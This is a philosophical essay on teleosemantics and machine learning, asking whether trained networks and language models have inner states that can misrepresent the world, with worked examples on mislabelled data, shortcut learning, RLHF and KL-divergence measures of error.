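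In this comparison, the examiner also needs a correct answer sheet and questions varied enough that the student can't pass by some trick. Even then, the examiner marks the answers, not the reasoning behind them.

The learning procedure lowers the average loss on the training images, which can differ from the expected loss. If no two training images are exactly alike, a large enough network can bring the average down almost to zero by memorising each image's label and giving it a probability close to 1. It would then output nearly 1 or nearly 0 for scenes in which the true chance is 0.7. Engineers guard against this by measuring the loss on labelled images kept out of training.

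### When the labels are wrong

In the formula for the expected loss, p is the probability of an obstacle *label*, which differs from the probability of an actual obstacle when people mislabel examples. How much harm these mistakes do depends on whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose the labellers get one image in ten wrong at random. If the true chance of an obstacle is t, the chance of an "obstacle" label is 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t). This is 0.9 when there is certainly an obstacle and 0.1 when there certainly isn't. A network that minimises the expected loss will be less confident than it should be, but it will still rank scenes correctly by how likely they are to contain an obstacle. Anyone who knows the error rate can also calculate the true chance from the output.

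Now suppose that the labellers are careful but always mistake puddles for obstacles. A network that gives a puddle a 99% chance of being an obstacle then has a loss of about 0.01 on it, while a network that correctly gives it a 1% chance has a loss of about 4.6, so training will favour the mistake. More images won't help if the same people label them. Testing the network on images kept out of training won't reveal the mistake either, because their labels contain the same error. The network will get a nearly perfect score even though the robot will brake at puddles.

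Log loss and natural selection can go wrong in different ways. If an animal's ancestors had treated puddles as obstacles, they would have lost some time walking around them, whatever anyone thought about puddles. Log loss compares predictions with labels, so it rewards accuracy about the world only if the labels are accurate. Somebody must therefore have had access to the truth before training began.

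A second robot with a tape measure could provide the labels instead of people, or the network could predict its camera's next image, with the actual image serving as the label. Either method removes the human labellers' mistakes, but the loss still measures how well the network's output matches a record. If the lens has a scratch that looks like a distant post, a network that predicts the images accurately will include the scratch in its predictions.

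### Shortcuts

A network can also lower the loss by using something that merely accompanies what the labels describe. Machine learning researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Suppose all the labels are correct, but the photographs with crates come from a warehouse with a concrete floor and those without crates come from an office with a carpet. A network that responds only to concrete will have the same zero loss as one that responds to crates. Testing on photographs held back from training won't reveal the difference, because crates and concrete appear together in those too.

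The shortcut may even give a lower loss than detecting the crates themselves. Suppose that half of the photographs contain crates, and that one crate in ten stands in shadow too deep for the camera to pick it up. A network that responds only to crates can't distinguish these photographs from photographs of empty floors. At best, it gives each photograph without a visible crate a 1 in 11 chance of containing one, and its average loss over all photographs is about 0.17 nats. The network that responds to concrete still has a loss of zero, but in the office, its robot will drive into a crate on the carpet.

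In images like the training photographs, a concrete floor means that there is a crate, and the network's output exactly matches the true conditional probabilities for those images. But the robot now sees scenes from outside that collection, where those probabilities no longer apply. Similarly, responding to shiny brown things presumably served the jewel beetle's ancestors well until people began leaving bottles around.

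The remedy is also similar to adding goal B in the patches example. With only goal A, the animal could confuse 1 with 9 without penalty, just as a network can confuse crates with concrete until its training set includes some crates on carpet and some empty concrete. Each addition removes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation that the shortcut relies on, so a million more photographs of crates in the warehouse would leave this one intact.

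### Outputs and inner states

The log loss scores the network's output, but *r*, the state whose correctness is in question, is in the middle of the network. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce *r* only to the extent that changing them affects the output. If later parts of the network did not use *r*, its value would not affect the loss.

The loss puts few constraints on *r* even when the network uses it. Dalla Riva proves that swapping the labels on an animal's percepts doesn't change how well it can perform, as long as the animal interprets the swapped labels accordingly. Similarly, if *r* falls when an obstacle is near instead of rising, and the network's later weights change sign to match, the output is the same for every image. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose one inner state represents the distance to the crate as twice its true value, another represents the robot's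 stopping distance as twice its true value, and the network brakes when the first is smaller than the second. The network will brake at exactly the right moments, even though both states are wrong.

A teleosemanticist might deny that these states are mistaken. On a theory like Millikan's, what the first state represents depends on what the later parts of the network need from it. They need a value twice the number of metres, so the state may represent the true distance on a doubled scale. This assumes that training gives inner states functions. The loss is the same whether one counts two errors or none, so it can't settle which description is right.

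A network with many different outputs may have less freedom in how it represents scenes, as an animal with many goals does. If a single layer must support estimates of distance, size and colour, it can't merge scenes that differ in any of these respects without raising the loss. Dalla Riva's theorem supports this, and its central part holds for any strictly proper loss. But the theorem guarantees only that the layer keeps these scenes distinct, not that any particular state in it is accurate.

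A low loss is weak evidence even of that. In one set of his simulations, agents had as many percepts as the world had states, so a completely faithful code was possible. About 65% of the agents ended up with such a code when the tasks called for very different responses to different states, but almost none did when some states made almost no difference to the tasks. Yet the second group had the lower average error, because its agents had merged states that hardly mattered, while the minority without a faithful code in the first group made large errors. By the same reasoning, a network may have a very low loss even though its inner states don't distinguish a crate from a painting of one, if paintings were rare enough in training.

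## Whether training gives network states the function of representing

To call *r* mistaken about a puddle, a teleosemanticist has to show that training gave *r* a function. Neander's definition rules this out because it refers to ancestors and genes, which a network doesn't have. Dretske and Papineau accept that learning can create functions, but they had in mind animals that learn from rewards, not a procedure that uses calculus to adjust millions of numbers. Whether *r* has a function therefore depends on which features of natural selection a process needs to create one.

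### Gradient descent compared with natural selection

An engineer could train the robot's network by literal selection. She would make a hundred copies, change each copy's weights slightly at random, measure their losses on the same photographs, keep only the best ten, and copy those to make the next hundred. This procedure has variation, competition and reproduction, and the final weights are there because of what earlier copies did.

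Gradient descent works on a single network. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower, without copying the network or building variants to compete with it. The network's weights carry over from one step to the next, much as an animal's body carries over from one day to the next.

Even so, the two procedures push the weights in the same direction. Suppose raising one weight lowers the loss three times as fast as raising another. If the engineer's random changes are small and equally likely in every direction, the ones that lower the loss will on average raise the first weight three times as much as the second. Gradient descent raises the two weights in the same ratio, without trial and error.

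Selected-effects theorists can't infer that one procedure creates functions just because another procedure with the same result does. They deny functions to Swampman, even though he is identical to a man who has them, so they need the history itself to be of the right kind.

The history of a single connection is more helpful. Suppose that the network computes q, the probability of an obstacle, by multiplying *r* by a weight w, adding the contributions of other states, and converting the sum into a probability with the logistic function. With log loss, each photograph changes w by

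$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y-q)\,r$$

where y is 1 if the label is "obstacle" and 0 if it isn't, and η is a small step size, say 0.1. If *r* is 0.8 for a photograph labelled "obstacle" and q is only 0.3, then w rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056. If *r* is 0.1 for a photograph of an empty floor and q is again 0.3, w falls by only 0.003. After thousands of photographs, w is large because *r* was high when the label was "obstacle" and the network's estimate was too low. These events really happened, even though the variant networks did not exist. The process closely resembles Dretske's example of the rat, in which rewards linked an inner state to a movement because the state indicated that a lamp was lit.

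Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that Dretske's learning stage presupposes a system that already has the right causal and functional organisation, so it can't explain how anything first comes to represent. The robot's network needs some organisation before training, since *r* must be connected to the output. But the weights start out random and the rule for changing them only multiplies three numbers, so nothing in this organisation has to represent anything yet. Wu also requires the system's own organisation to treat a mismatch as a failure, which is close to what Adams and Maher require of a representation. This is a reason to demand more than a function, but it doesn't count against the claim that training creates a function.

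A trait has a selected effect only if it persists because of what it did. A weight that has no influence on the output doesn't meet this condition. Training to reduce the loss leaves it at its random starting value, and it has no more of a function than the thumping of the heart. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.1%, an idle weight falls to about 37% of its starting value after a thousand steps and below 1% after five thousand. With weight decay, a weight can stay large only if lowering it would raise the loss, so it persists because of its effects on the network's output for the training photographs.

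### Functions without reproduction

Two philosophers have proposed accounts of function that fit such cases better than Neander's does. On Justin Garson's generalised selected effects theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it to be reproduced *or retained* better than other members of a population. He had in mind the brain, where some connections between neurons last while their neighbours wither, although no connection has offspring. Hard stones on a beach also outlast soft ones because they are hard, but resisting the waves isn't their function. Garson excludes them because they don't affect each other's chances of lasting, and so don't form a population in his sense.

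Connections in a network affect each other during training. Suppose that two states both accompany obstacles, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0.5, and that training stops once their contributions to the output add up to 4. Both weights start at zero, and each step raises them in proportion to the states' values, so they end at 3.2 and 1.6. Without the stronger state, the weaker one's weight would have risen to 8. Both weights grow in response to the same error, and the stronger state's contribution reduces that error, so the weaker state's weight grows less.

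It is less clear whether this satisfies Garson's theory. The weaker connection remains in the network with a smaller weight, whereas his theory concerns some items being retained and others not. Weight decay brings training closer to this, because it shrinks connections that contribute nothing towards zero. So gradient descent satisfies his theory if a connection with a large weight counts as better retained than one with a small weight.

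In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea defines a *task function* as an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions, and that something has stabilised. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, as can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to an organism's own survival. Deliberate design can also make an outcome a task function. Shea's account does not require a population, and Landau and Keren recommend it for AI because it doesn't depend on biological evolution.

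A network trained by gradient descent easily meets Shea's conditions for a task function. It labels crates correctly whether they are pale or dark, in dim light or bright, and feedback from the loss stabilised this outcome. But in training the network only labelled photographs. Engineers, not gradient descent, made stopping in front of obstacles a task function by connecting the network's output to the robot's brakes.

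Shea assigns functions first to what a system achieves, and then asks which properties of its inner states explain the achievement. On his theory, *r* represents obstacles if the correlation between *r* and obstacles explains how the network gets its labels right. The explanation must also include how later parts of the network use *r*, so a correlation they don't use gives *r* no content.

Such a generous account may give functions to too many things. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on a blog post about language models, points out that engineers also tune the settings of industrial controllers until they guide a machine successfully, and asks how this differs from training a network. On Shea's account, the controller's settings may have functions just as the network's states do. Teleosemanticists who find it absurd that a controller represents anything can accept that its settings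 have functions and add a further condition for representation, as Schulte does when he requires a constancy mechanism.

### How a language model might represent more than text

The robot has a camera, but a language model takes in only text. It is a network that outputs a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In *pre-training*, engineers lower its log loss on a huge collection of human writing. The model receives the word "crate" among other words, never an image of a crate, and it processes the words as lists of numbers called vectors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses the objection that such models don't represent the world because their makers trained them only to predict the next word.

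*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces the worry to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of symbols leads only to other strings. In a more recent thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to reply in place of one of the islanders, but it has never seen a coconut, and its messages about coconuts don't seem to mean anything to it.

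Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can still be about the world, however people interpret them. They distinguish the connection between a representation and the thing it represents from other relations that researchers also call "grounding", such as the connection between a word and a sensory image. A sensory image alone can't solve the octopus's problem, because one would still have to explain what makes the image about coconuts. They hold that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing through some causal chain and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

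A language model is causally connected to the world through people. Writers see fires and write about them, so the patterns in their writing reflect how fires behave, and training on that writing shapes the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that many human thoughts depend on similar connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Unlike people, a language model relies on such connections for everything.

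Their main argument about the selection condition concerns fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and engineers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The raters' instructions usually ask them to prefer factually accurate answers. If a state helps the model give accurate answers because it carries information about the world, fine-tuning tends to preserve it for that reason. On this argument, the state gains the function of tracking the world. It keeps this function even if the model often makes things up, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs although most never do.

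Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model also has the function of predicting tokens. They call this its *proximate* function and hold that tracking the world can be an *ultimate* function, which the model fulfils by predicting tokens. Similarly, the frog's visual system responds to things in the pond by responding to light.

They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes do the same without any raters. Writers can describe a single situation in a vast number of ways. A network that memorised every description would need far more weights than one that had a state for the situation itself and used it to predict many different continuations. Lowering the loss therefore favours states that track the situation. The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed states that record which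 squares are empty and which player occupies the others. When researchers changed one of these states, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Ordinary text doesn't have rules as strict as Othello's, so Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to certain domains.

They also suggest that a trained model can acquire functions while reading a single prompt. Given a few colour names followed by the numbers that computers use for those colours, a large language model can often supply roughly the right numbers for a new name. Its weights don't change, so the states that do this haven't had time to acquire a function by persisting because of past successes. Millikan's account of honeybees suggests a better explanation, since it holds that a new dance derives its function from the mechanism that produces it. If pre-training gave the model a mechanism for working out what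 a prompt requires, a new state could derive its function from that mechanism.

Since history matters on this view, two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a trained model. Like Swampman, it represents nothing, though brief fine-tuning would begin to change that. They also imagine a network that is only pre-trained but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also been fine-tuned. It lacks whatever contents the other model's states gained from fine-tuning.

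For the same reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. In SayCan, a language model breaks down an instruction into simple actions for a robot. Nobody adjusts the language model according to whether the robot succeeds, so its states represent no more than they did before. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer models whose training combines images and language with records of a robot's movements. Some states in these models persist because they help the robot achieve a particular result.

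### Whose judgement the feedback follows

Gradient descent can satisfy an account of function without giving a state the function of tracking facts about the world. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) grants that training is real selection, but asks "selection against what?" In the formula for w, the term y stands for the label, not for an obstacle. For a language model, the corresponding term stands for the next token in the text during pre-training and for a person's rating during fine-tuning.

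In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects specifically to the role of fine-tuning. Pre-training accounts for most of what makes a language model impressive, and he finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should decide whether the model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a simple organism can have states with content while a complicated machine has none, so what makes a model impressive need not be what gives it content. The reply is fair, but they still have to show that fine-tuning introduces the standard they need.

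Cojocariu argues that training does not give network states the function of representing. A frog has to catch flies to survive, so the same animal that represents flies starves when its states are wrong. A language model faces no such consequence when it is wrong about fire. Instead, a rater who has seen fires compares its answer with her own beliefs and scores it, and only the score affects the weights. Cojocariu concludes that the model's link to the world comes from the rater.

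But a standard set by someone else can still concern the world. An experimenter decides when the rat in Dretske's example gets food, and a guide dog learns to stop at kerbs because a trainer who can see them rewards it for stopping. It would be strange to say that the dog's state represents the trainer's opinion rather than the kerb. However, kerbs also affect the dog through its eyes, and on a theory like Neander's, that is a reason to say the state represents the kerb. The robot's camera gives a similar reason to say that its states represent crates rather than labels. A language model that takes in only text has no such link to the thing it is asked about, so what its states represent depends more on the history of selection.

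*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws a more definite conclusion from the same concern, arguing that current language models have serious difficulty meeting the teleosemantic requirement about selection. According to the paper, the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings.

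Millikan's theory strongly supports this conclusion. On her account, the frog's state represents the fly rather than the light on its retina, because only the fly feeds the frog. In fine-tuning, a high score corresponds to the food. A rater gives a high score to an answer she believes and a low one to an answer she disbelieves, so the fact affects the score only by affecting what she believes. The reasoning that favours the fly over the light therefore also favours the rater's belief over the fact as the content of the model's state.

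Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that a pupil whose teacher rewards correct answers about uranium ends up with beliefs about uranium, not about the teacher's beliefs. But the pupil can use these beliefs for other things, such as staying away from a reactor, and may suffer if the teacher was wrong. Feedback that depends on the facts plays a comparable role for a model. If engineers adjust a model according to whether a robot's arm picked up a cup, a state that carries information about the cup persists because of where the cup was, whatever anyone believed. The argument from fine-tuning is therefore stronger for the newer robot models than for the chatbots it was first meant for.

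The paper's claim about pre-training seems right as a default, but tracking the world can sometimes help to predict text. Suppose some of the Othello transcripts recorded a move incorrectly. The players would have continued from the real position, so their later moves would fit the real board rather than the record. A network that worked out the real position would predict those moves better than one that calculated the position from the record. Its states would then persist because they matched the board. If the transcripts contain no errors, the real position always matches the one calculated from the recorded moves, so lowering the loss gives no reason to choose one over the other as what the states represent.

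Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from being coupled to it. A frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but a language model's weights stay the same when the world changes. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their own use of words like "heavy" and "outside" soon changes, while the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. This lack of coupling distinguishes the model's states from perception, but not from stored belief. Someone who hasn't heard that a shop has closed still has a belief about the shop, though it is now false. The advice to step outside is dangerous on Mars because it doesn't fit the facts there, so the example does not show that the states behind it are about nothing.

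Part of Cojocariu's disagreement is more basic than the question of fine-tuning. He holds that grounding begins with an organism's own experience of things that matter to it, and that an animal without language can have such a connection to the world without representing anything. On that view, it is doubtful that even the frog's state has content, so teleosemantics would be wrong about frogs as well as language models. His point about raters does not depend on this view.

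Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats language models as models in the scientist's sense. He proposes that they model a class of appropriate linguistic output, which their makers construct, rather than the world itself. The makers' choices would then set the standard of correctness, much as an engineer's purposes do for a thermostat.

### A falsehood that many people repeat

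People often say that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, although goldfish in experiments have remembered things for months. Suppose a language model receives the words "A goldfish's memory lasts about three", and in its training text "seconds" follows these words 80% of the time and "months" follows them 20% of the time. A state *m* in the middle of the network takes a high value, the model gives "seconds" a probability of 0.8, and it completes the sentence with the falsehood.

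A probability of 0.8 is exactly right as a prediction of the text. It gives the lowest possible expected log loss, about 0.50 nats. A model that gave "months" a probability of 0.99 would be right about goldfish, but its expected loss would be about 3.69 nats. Pre-training on this text would therefore lower the probability it gives to the true answer.

The completed sentence is false in either case, because the English words already have a meaning. Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no mental states that are about anything. So the falsehood of the sentence doesn't by itself show that *m* is mistaken. That depends on the function of *m*:

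| Function of *m* | What must be the case for *m* to be correct | Whether *m* is correct |
|---|---|---|
| To predict the training text | "Seconds" is the usual continuation | Correct |
| To track what raters believe | Raters believe that goldfish forget within seconds | Correct only if they believe the myth |
| To track the fact | Goldfish forget within seconds | Incorrect |

The activation of *m*, the later parts of the network and the goldfish are the same in every row.

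Teleosemantics can't easily use *m*'s own history to give it the function in the last row. On Millikan's theory, the content of a state is a condition that held on the occasions when the state led to success. Papineau's vervet monkeys could give mostly false alarms and their call would still mean eagles, because the few real eagles explained why the call survived. But *m* has had no comparable successes, because goldfish have never forgotten things within three seconds. Every time *m* lowered the loss, it did so because the text contained "seconds". If *m* gets its content only from its own history, it is about the text, and it is correct.

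To count *m* as a mistake, a teleosemanticist has to look at the mechanism that produces it. Suppose that the same part of the network also produces states for how long elephants live and how far salmon swim, and that training preserved this part because those states matched the facts. Then *m* could get its content from the mechanism's general rule, as a dance that no bee has performed before does, and would falsely represent that goldfish forget within seconds. Whether any real model has such a mechanism depends on what preserved it. For most true sentences, the fact, the usual wording and the raters' beliefs agree, so each would explain the mechanism's success equally well. They differ only in cases like the goldfish, and if the feedback in those cases matched the usual wording or the raters' beliefs instead of the facts, the mechanism's history doesn't support the claim that its function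 is to track facts.

Correcting the answer wouldn't necessarily change what *m* represents. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer "months" by weakening the connection between *m* and the output, while *m* still correctly predicts what people usually write. The model would still need such a state to continue a story in which a child repeats the myth.

One of the two identical networks that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine can be mistaken about goldfish while the other is not. Suppose that fine-tuning with feedback that depended on the facts gave the relevant mechanism in one network the function of tracking facts about animals, but failed to correct its answer about goldfish. In that network, *m* is mistaken. The other network has the same weights by coincidence after pre-training alone, so its *m* may be a correct prediction of the text. Because the two networks produce the same activations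 and the same sentence for every prompt, even an engineer with complete access to both would need to know how each was trained to tell which was in error.

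## Measuring misrepresentation inside a predictive model

On a teleosemantic view, the network's training history determines whether *m* is wrong about goldfish, but the network can't access that history. Yet animals learn from many of their mistakes without a teacher, so at least some errors must leave traces that an animal can use. In 2018 the philosophers Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy proposed measuring misrepresentation by the KL divergence between two of the system's own probability distributions. They count the system as misrepresenting the world when the divergence is above zero. The measure doesn't depend on practical success, and applying it doesn't require checking the world independently.

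Their proposal belongs to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and changes its states to reduce the *prediction error*. This error is the difference between the input it predicted and the input it received. Suppose the robot estimates that an obstacle is 3 metres away, and a new reading gives 2 metres. If the reading is three times as precise as the earlier estimate (precision is the inverse of variance), Bayes' rule moves the estimate three quarters of the way, to 2.25 metres. According to the theory, the brain does this at many levels at once. Each level sends predictions to the level below, which sends back the remaining error.

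The next input serves as a label, so the system needs no teacher. This matters to Kiefer and Hohwy because a teacher's understanding of the labels would itself need explaining.

### Generative and recognition models

A *generative model* describes how hidden states of the world cause inputs. It gives each hidden state *z* a prior probability p(z), and each input *x* a likelihood p(x | z), which is the probability of *x* occurring in that state. A *recognition model* starts from the input and produces q(z), an estimate of how probable each hidden state is.

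The best estimate, given the generative model, is the posterior probability that follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}$$

The overall probability of the input, p(x), is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible hidden state. If a scene has thirty features that may each be present or absent, the sum has more than a billion terms, and with fifty features it has about a million billion. Facchin writes in *Are generative models structural representations?* that exact inference is often intractable for this reason, so predictive processing supposes that the brain approximates it. For example, a recognition model could treat the thirty features as independent and store only thirty probabilities.

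It may seem that a system couldn't bring q closer to a posterior that it can't compute. But it can do so by reducing a different quantity, the *free energy*, which machine learning researchers had used since the 1990s to train networks without labels:

$$F = \sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(x,z)}$$

Here p(x, z) is the likelihood times the prior, so there is no need to divide by p(x). The sum still covers every hidden state, but it is an average weighted by q, and a system can estimate an average from a few samples. Since p(x, z) equals p(z | x) times p(x), the free energy also splits into two parts:

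$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) - \ln p(x)$$

The second part, −ln p(x), is the surprise of the input under the generative model. It doesn't depend on q, so for a fixed input and generative model, any change to q that lowers the free energy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

Suppose the hidden state is whether an obstacle is near or far, and the generative model treats these as equally likely. It gives the image a probability of 0.8 if the obstacle is near and 0.2 if it is far. The probability of the image is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is 0.693 nats, and the posterior probability of "near" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A recognition model that gives "near" a probability of 0.6 has a KL divergence from this posterior of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105 nats. The free energy is the sum of the surprise and the divergence, about 0.798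 nats.

| Recognition estimate for "near" | KL divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.798 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.693 | 0.787 |

### An internal measure and an external one

Kiefer and Hohwy call the KL term a subjectively accessible measure of misrepresentation. By this measure, the recognition model misrepresents the scene in every row except the third.

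In 1983 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski measured the discrepancy between a network's internal model and its environment by comparing the inputs the network would generate with the inputs the environment produces. Kiefer and Hohwy considered this measure but objected that two quite different arrangements of hidden causes could produce the same inputs. A measure of misrepresentation should concern the causes, and the divergence between q and the posterior does, because both are distributions over hypotheses about those causes.

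But the posterior is only as good as the generative model behind it. Kiefer and Hohwy accept this and call the internal measure relative. A divergence of zero means that the recognition model doesn't misrepresent the world *as the generative model represents it*. For objective misrepresentation they propose a second divergence, from the posterior to c(z), the distribution determined by the actual causes in the environment. An outside observer could in principle calculate this second divergence, although finding c(z) would be hard. The system itself can't calculate it. They argue that the internal measure is nevertheless very likely to track the external one over time, because the world produces the inputs from which the generative model learns.

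The external measure works only as an average over many scenes. In any single scene the obstacle is either near or far. If it is far, and c therefore gives "near" a probability of zero, the divergence from c is infinite whether the posterior for "near" is 0.8 or 0.001. So c has to describe how often obstacles are near when the robot receives an image of this kind, and Kiefer and Hohwy do present both measures as measures of average misrepresentation.

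The internal measure can detect real mistakes. Suppose an image fits either a small crate nearby or a large crate far away, and the generative model gives each a posterior probability of 0.5 and the other two combinations zero. A recognition model that treats size and distance as independent can't represent this posterior. If it gave "near" and "small" a probability of 0.5 each, it would give a probability of 0.25 to a large crate nearby, which the posterior excludes. The best it can do is give one possibility, say the small crate nearby, a probability of 1. The divergence is then ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which correctly reflects that the recognition model is far too confident.

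The example also shows a limit on a system's access to this measure. The robot's free energy is as low as its recognition model can make it, so the robot can't tell from the free energy that its estimate is overconfident. To isolate the KL term, it would have to subtract the surprise, which requires p(x), the sum it was trying to avoid. This is easy with two hidden states, but in a realistic model the system usually couldn't tell whether a free energy of 0.798 consisted of a surprise of 0.693 and a divergence of 0.105, or of a surprise of 0.798 and no divergence. A large system can normally detect that one estimate is better than another for the same input, but not how far the better one still is from the posterior.

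### When the divergence is zero

Suppose the recognition estimate is 0.8, so the KL term is zero, but the obstacle is in fact far away. This alone isn't a serious objection, because if the generative model is right, one in five obstacles that produce such an image is far away. Similarly, a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance isn't wrong if the day stays dry. But if the robot settles on the more probable hypothesis and *r* goes high, *r* is wrong about this scene, and the internal measure doesn't register the error.

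The likelihoods can also be wrong, which is more damaging. Suppose that fog has settled in the corridor, and that half of near obstacles and half of far ones now produce this image. The image then carries no information about distance, and the right estimate for "near" is 0.5. The generative model still uses the likelihoods 0.8 and 0.2, so an estimate of 0.8 has an internal divergence of zero, although its external divergence is about 0.193. If the recognition model moved to the correct estimate of 0.5, its internal divergence would rise to 0.223, and the measure would count the correction as a misrepresentation.

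The surprise doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the generative model predicts that this image will occur half the time, and in the fog it does.

Kiefer and Hohwy can answer that no real system has so little evidence. They stress that a brain combines several senses and makes predictions over time, and they think the chance of matching all those inputs with the wrong causes is negligible. Suppose that the robot also detects whether an object's image grows over the next second, as it does for 90% of near obstacles and 10% of far ones. After the first image, the generative model assigns growth a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In the fog, growth follows only half the time. The wrong likelihoods now add an average of about 0.131 nats of surprise per observation, which the robot can reduce by learning better ones.

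This is a good answer to the claim that the system could never discover its mistake, but the evidence comes from the surprise term. The KL term stays at zero if the recognition model always matches the current posterior, whether the likelihoods are wrong, improving or accurate. The extreme case is a generative model with a single hypothesis, "something is out there". Its posterior is always 1, so any recognition model will match it, and the system never misrepresents anything by the internal measure.

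A rise in surprise is also ambiguous. Some inputs are unpredictable even for a perfect model, and the system can't determine from its average surprise how much is due to noise and how much to gaps in its model.

Kiefer and Hohwy use a case of ignorance to show how their view handles the disjunction problem. A system might have a single hypothesis that covers both dogs and sheep. In a village where dogs stand about 50 centimetres high and sheep about 80, and both are equally common, a single bell curve for the height of a "dog-or-sheep" will peak at 65 centimetres, a height that hardly any of the animals have. The system will therefore predict its inputs worse than one with separate hypotheses for the two animals. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that applying the merged hypothesis to a sheep is a misrepresentation, even though it is true that the animal is a dog or a sheep. They contrast this with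 a system that has both hypotheses and is unsure which to apply.

This improves on a simple causal theory, which gives no reason to prefer the finer hypothesis. But they hold that a model which is too crude, or which treats noise as a pattern, will have larger divergences of both kinds on average. The algebra doesn't support this for the internal divergence, since the merged hypothesis can match its own posterior exactly. They also have to accept that there is no deep difference between ignorance and structural misrepresentation. That seems too strong, because a map that leaves out the footpaths may still be right about every road it includes.

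### Information without content

Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, reject the measure for a more basic reason. They argue that a KL divergence measures information, which reduces, through some further steps, to covariance. Facts about covariance, such as that between smoke and fire, don't entail facts about content. So they see no reason to think the divergence measures misrepresentation, and they defend an account on which a brain does this kind of Bayesian optimisation without representing anything.

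If one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 80% of the time, the divergence of the first from the second is about 0.105 nats, the same as for the recognition estimate of 0.6. Yet neither coin misrepresents the other. The divergence measures misrepresentation only if the two distributions already represent something, and we can't tell from the formula whether they do.

The best reply is that Kiefer and Hohwy explain content by structural correspondence, not by KL divergence. On their view, the whole network of hypotheses represents the environment because the dependencies among the hypotheses mirror dependencies among causes, and a single hypothesis gets its content from its place in the network. The coins belong to no such network. Kiefer and Hohwy use the divergence to measure error only after fixing content in this way, just as a surveyor who knows which field a map depicts can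 measure how far off the map is. The step from KL divergence to covariance also seems doubtful for this use of the formula, because covariance holds across many occasions, whereas q and the posterior are distributions over the same hypotheses after a single input.

Kirchhoff and Robertson are right that the divergence doesn't supply content. But they would be wrong to infer from this alone that it can't measure error in states that have content for some other reason. The structural account then has to explain where that content comes from. Facchin argues that the only argument so far for a structural similarity between generative models and the world is flawed. Even if the similarity exists, how much it would settle is an open question.

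### Prediction errors as signals

Functions can also supply the content. In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) keep the structural account for the models in the brain and apply Millikan's theory to the signals that pass between them. Each level of the hierarchy produces signals for its neighbours and consumes theirs. As with the beaver's tail slap, a signal represents the condition that explains why the consumer benefits from responding to the signal.

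When a level sends a prediction down, the signal represents something about the input to come and, through it, about the world. The prediction error that the level below sends back represents how far that prediction departed from the input, so it represents another representation's inaccuracy. Pain and Mann adapt this idea from Shea, who argued for it in the simpler case of the signals that some brain systems use to compare expected and actual rewards. They add that a prediction error also has the function of leading the receiving level to revise its hypothesis or to bring about a movement.

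On this account, a prediction error can itself be wrong. If a faulty connection doubles the signal, the signal will represent a half-metre discrepancy as a metre. Kiefer and Hohwy's measure does not allow for this, because they take relative misrepresentation to consist in the divergence itself. A prediction error of zero can also be correct even though the hypothesis behind the prediction is false. In Pain and Mann's example, somebody wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner, which is actually a pile of clothes on a chair. In the dark, the figure hypothesis predicts the input well, so there is little error for the signals to represent. The falsehood is in what the predictions represent about the corner, and the person discovers it by turning on the light.

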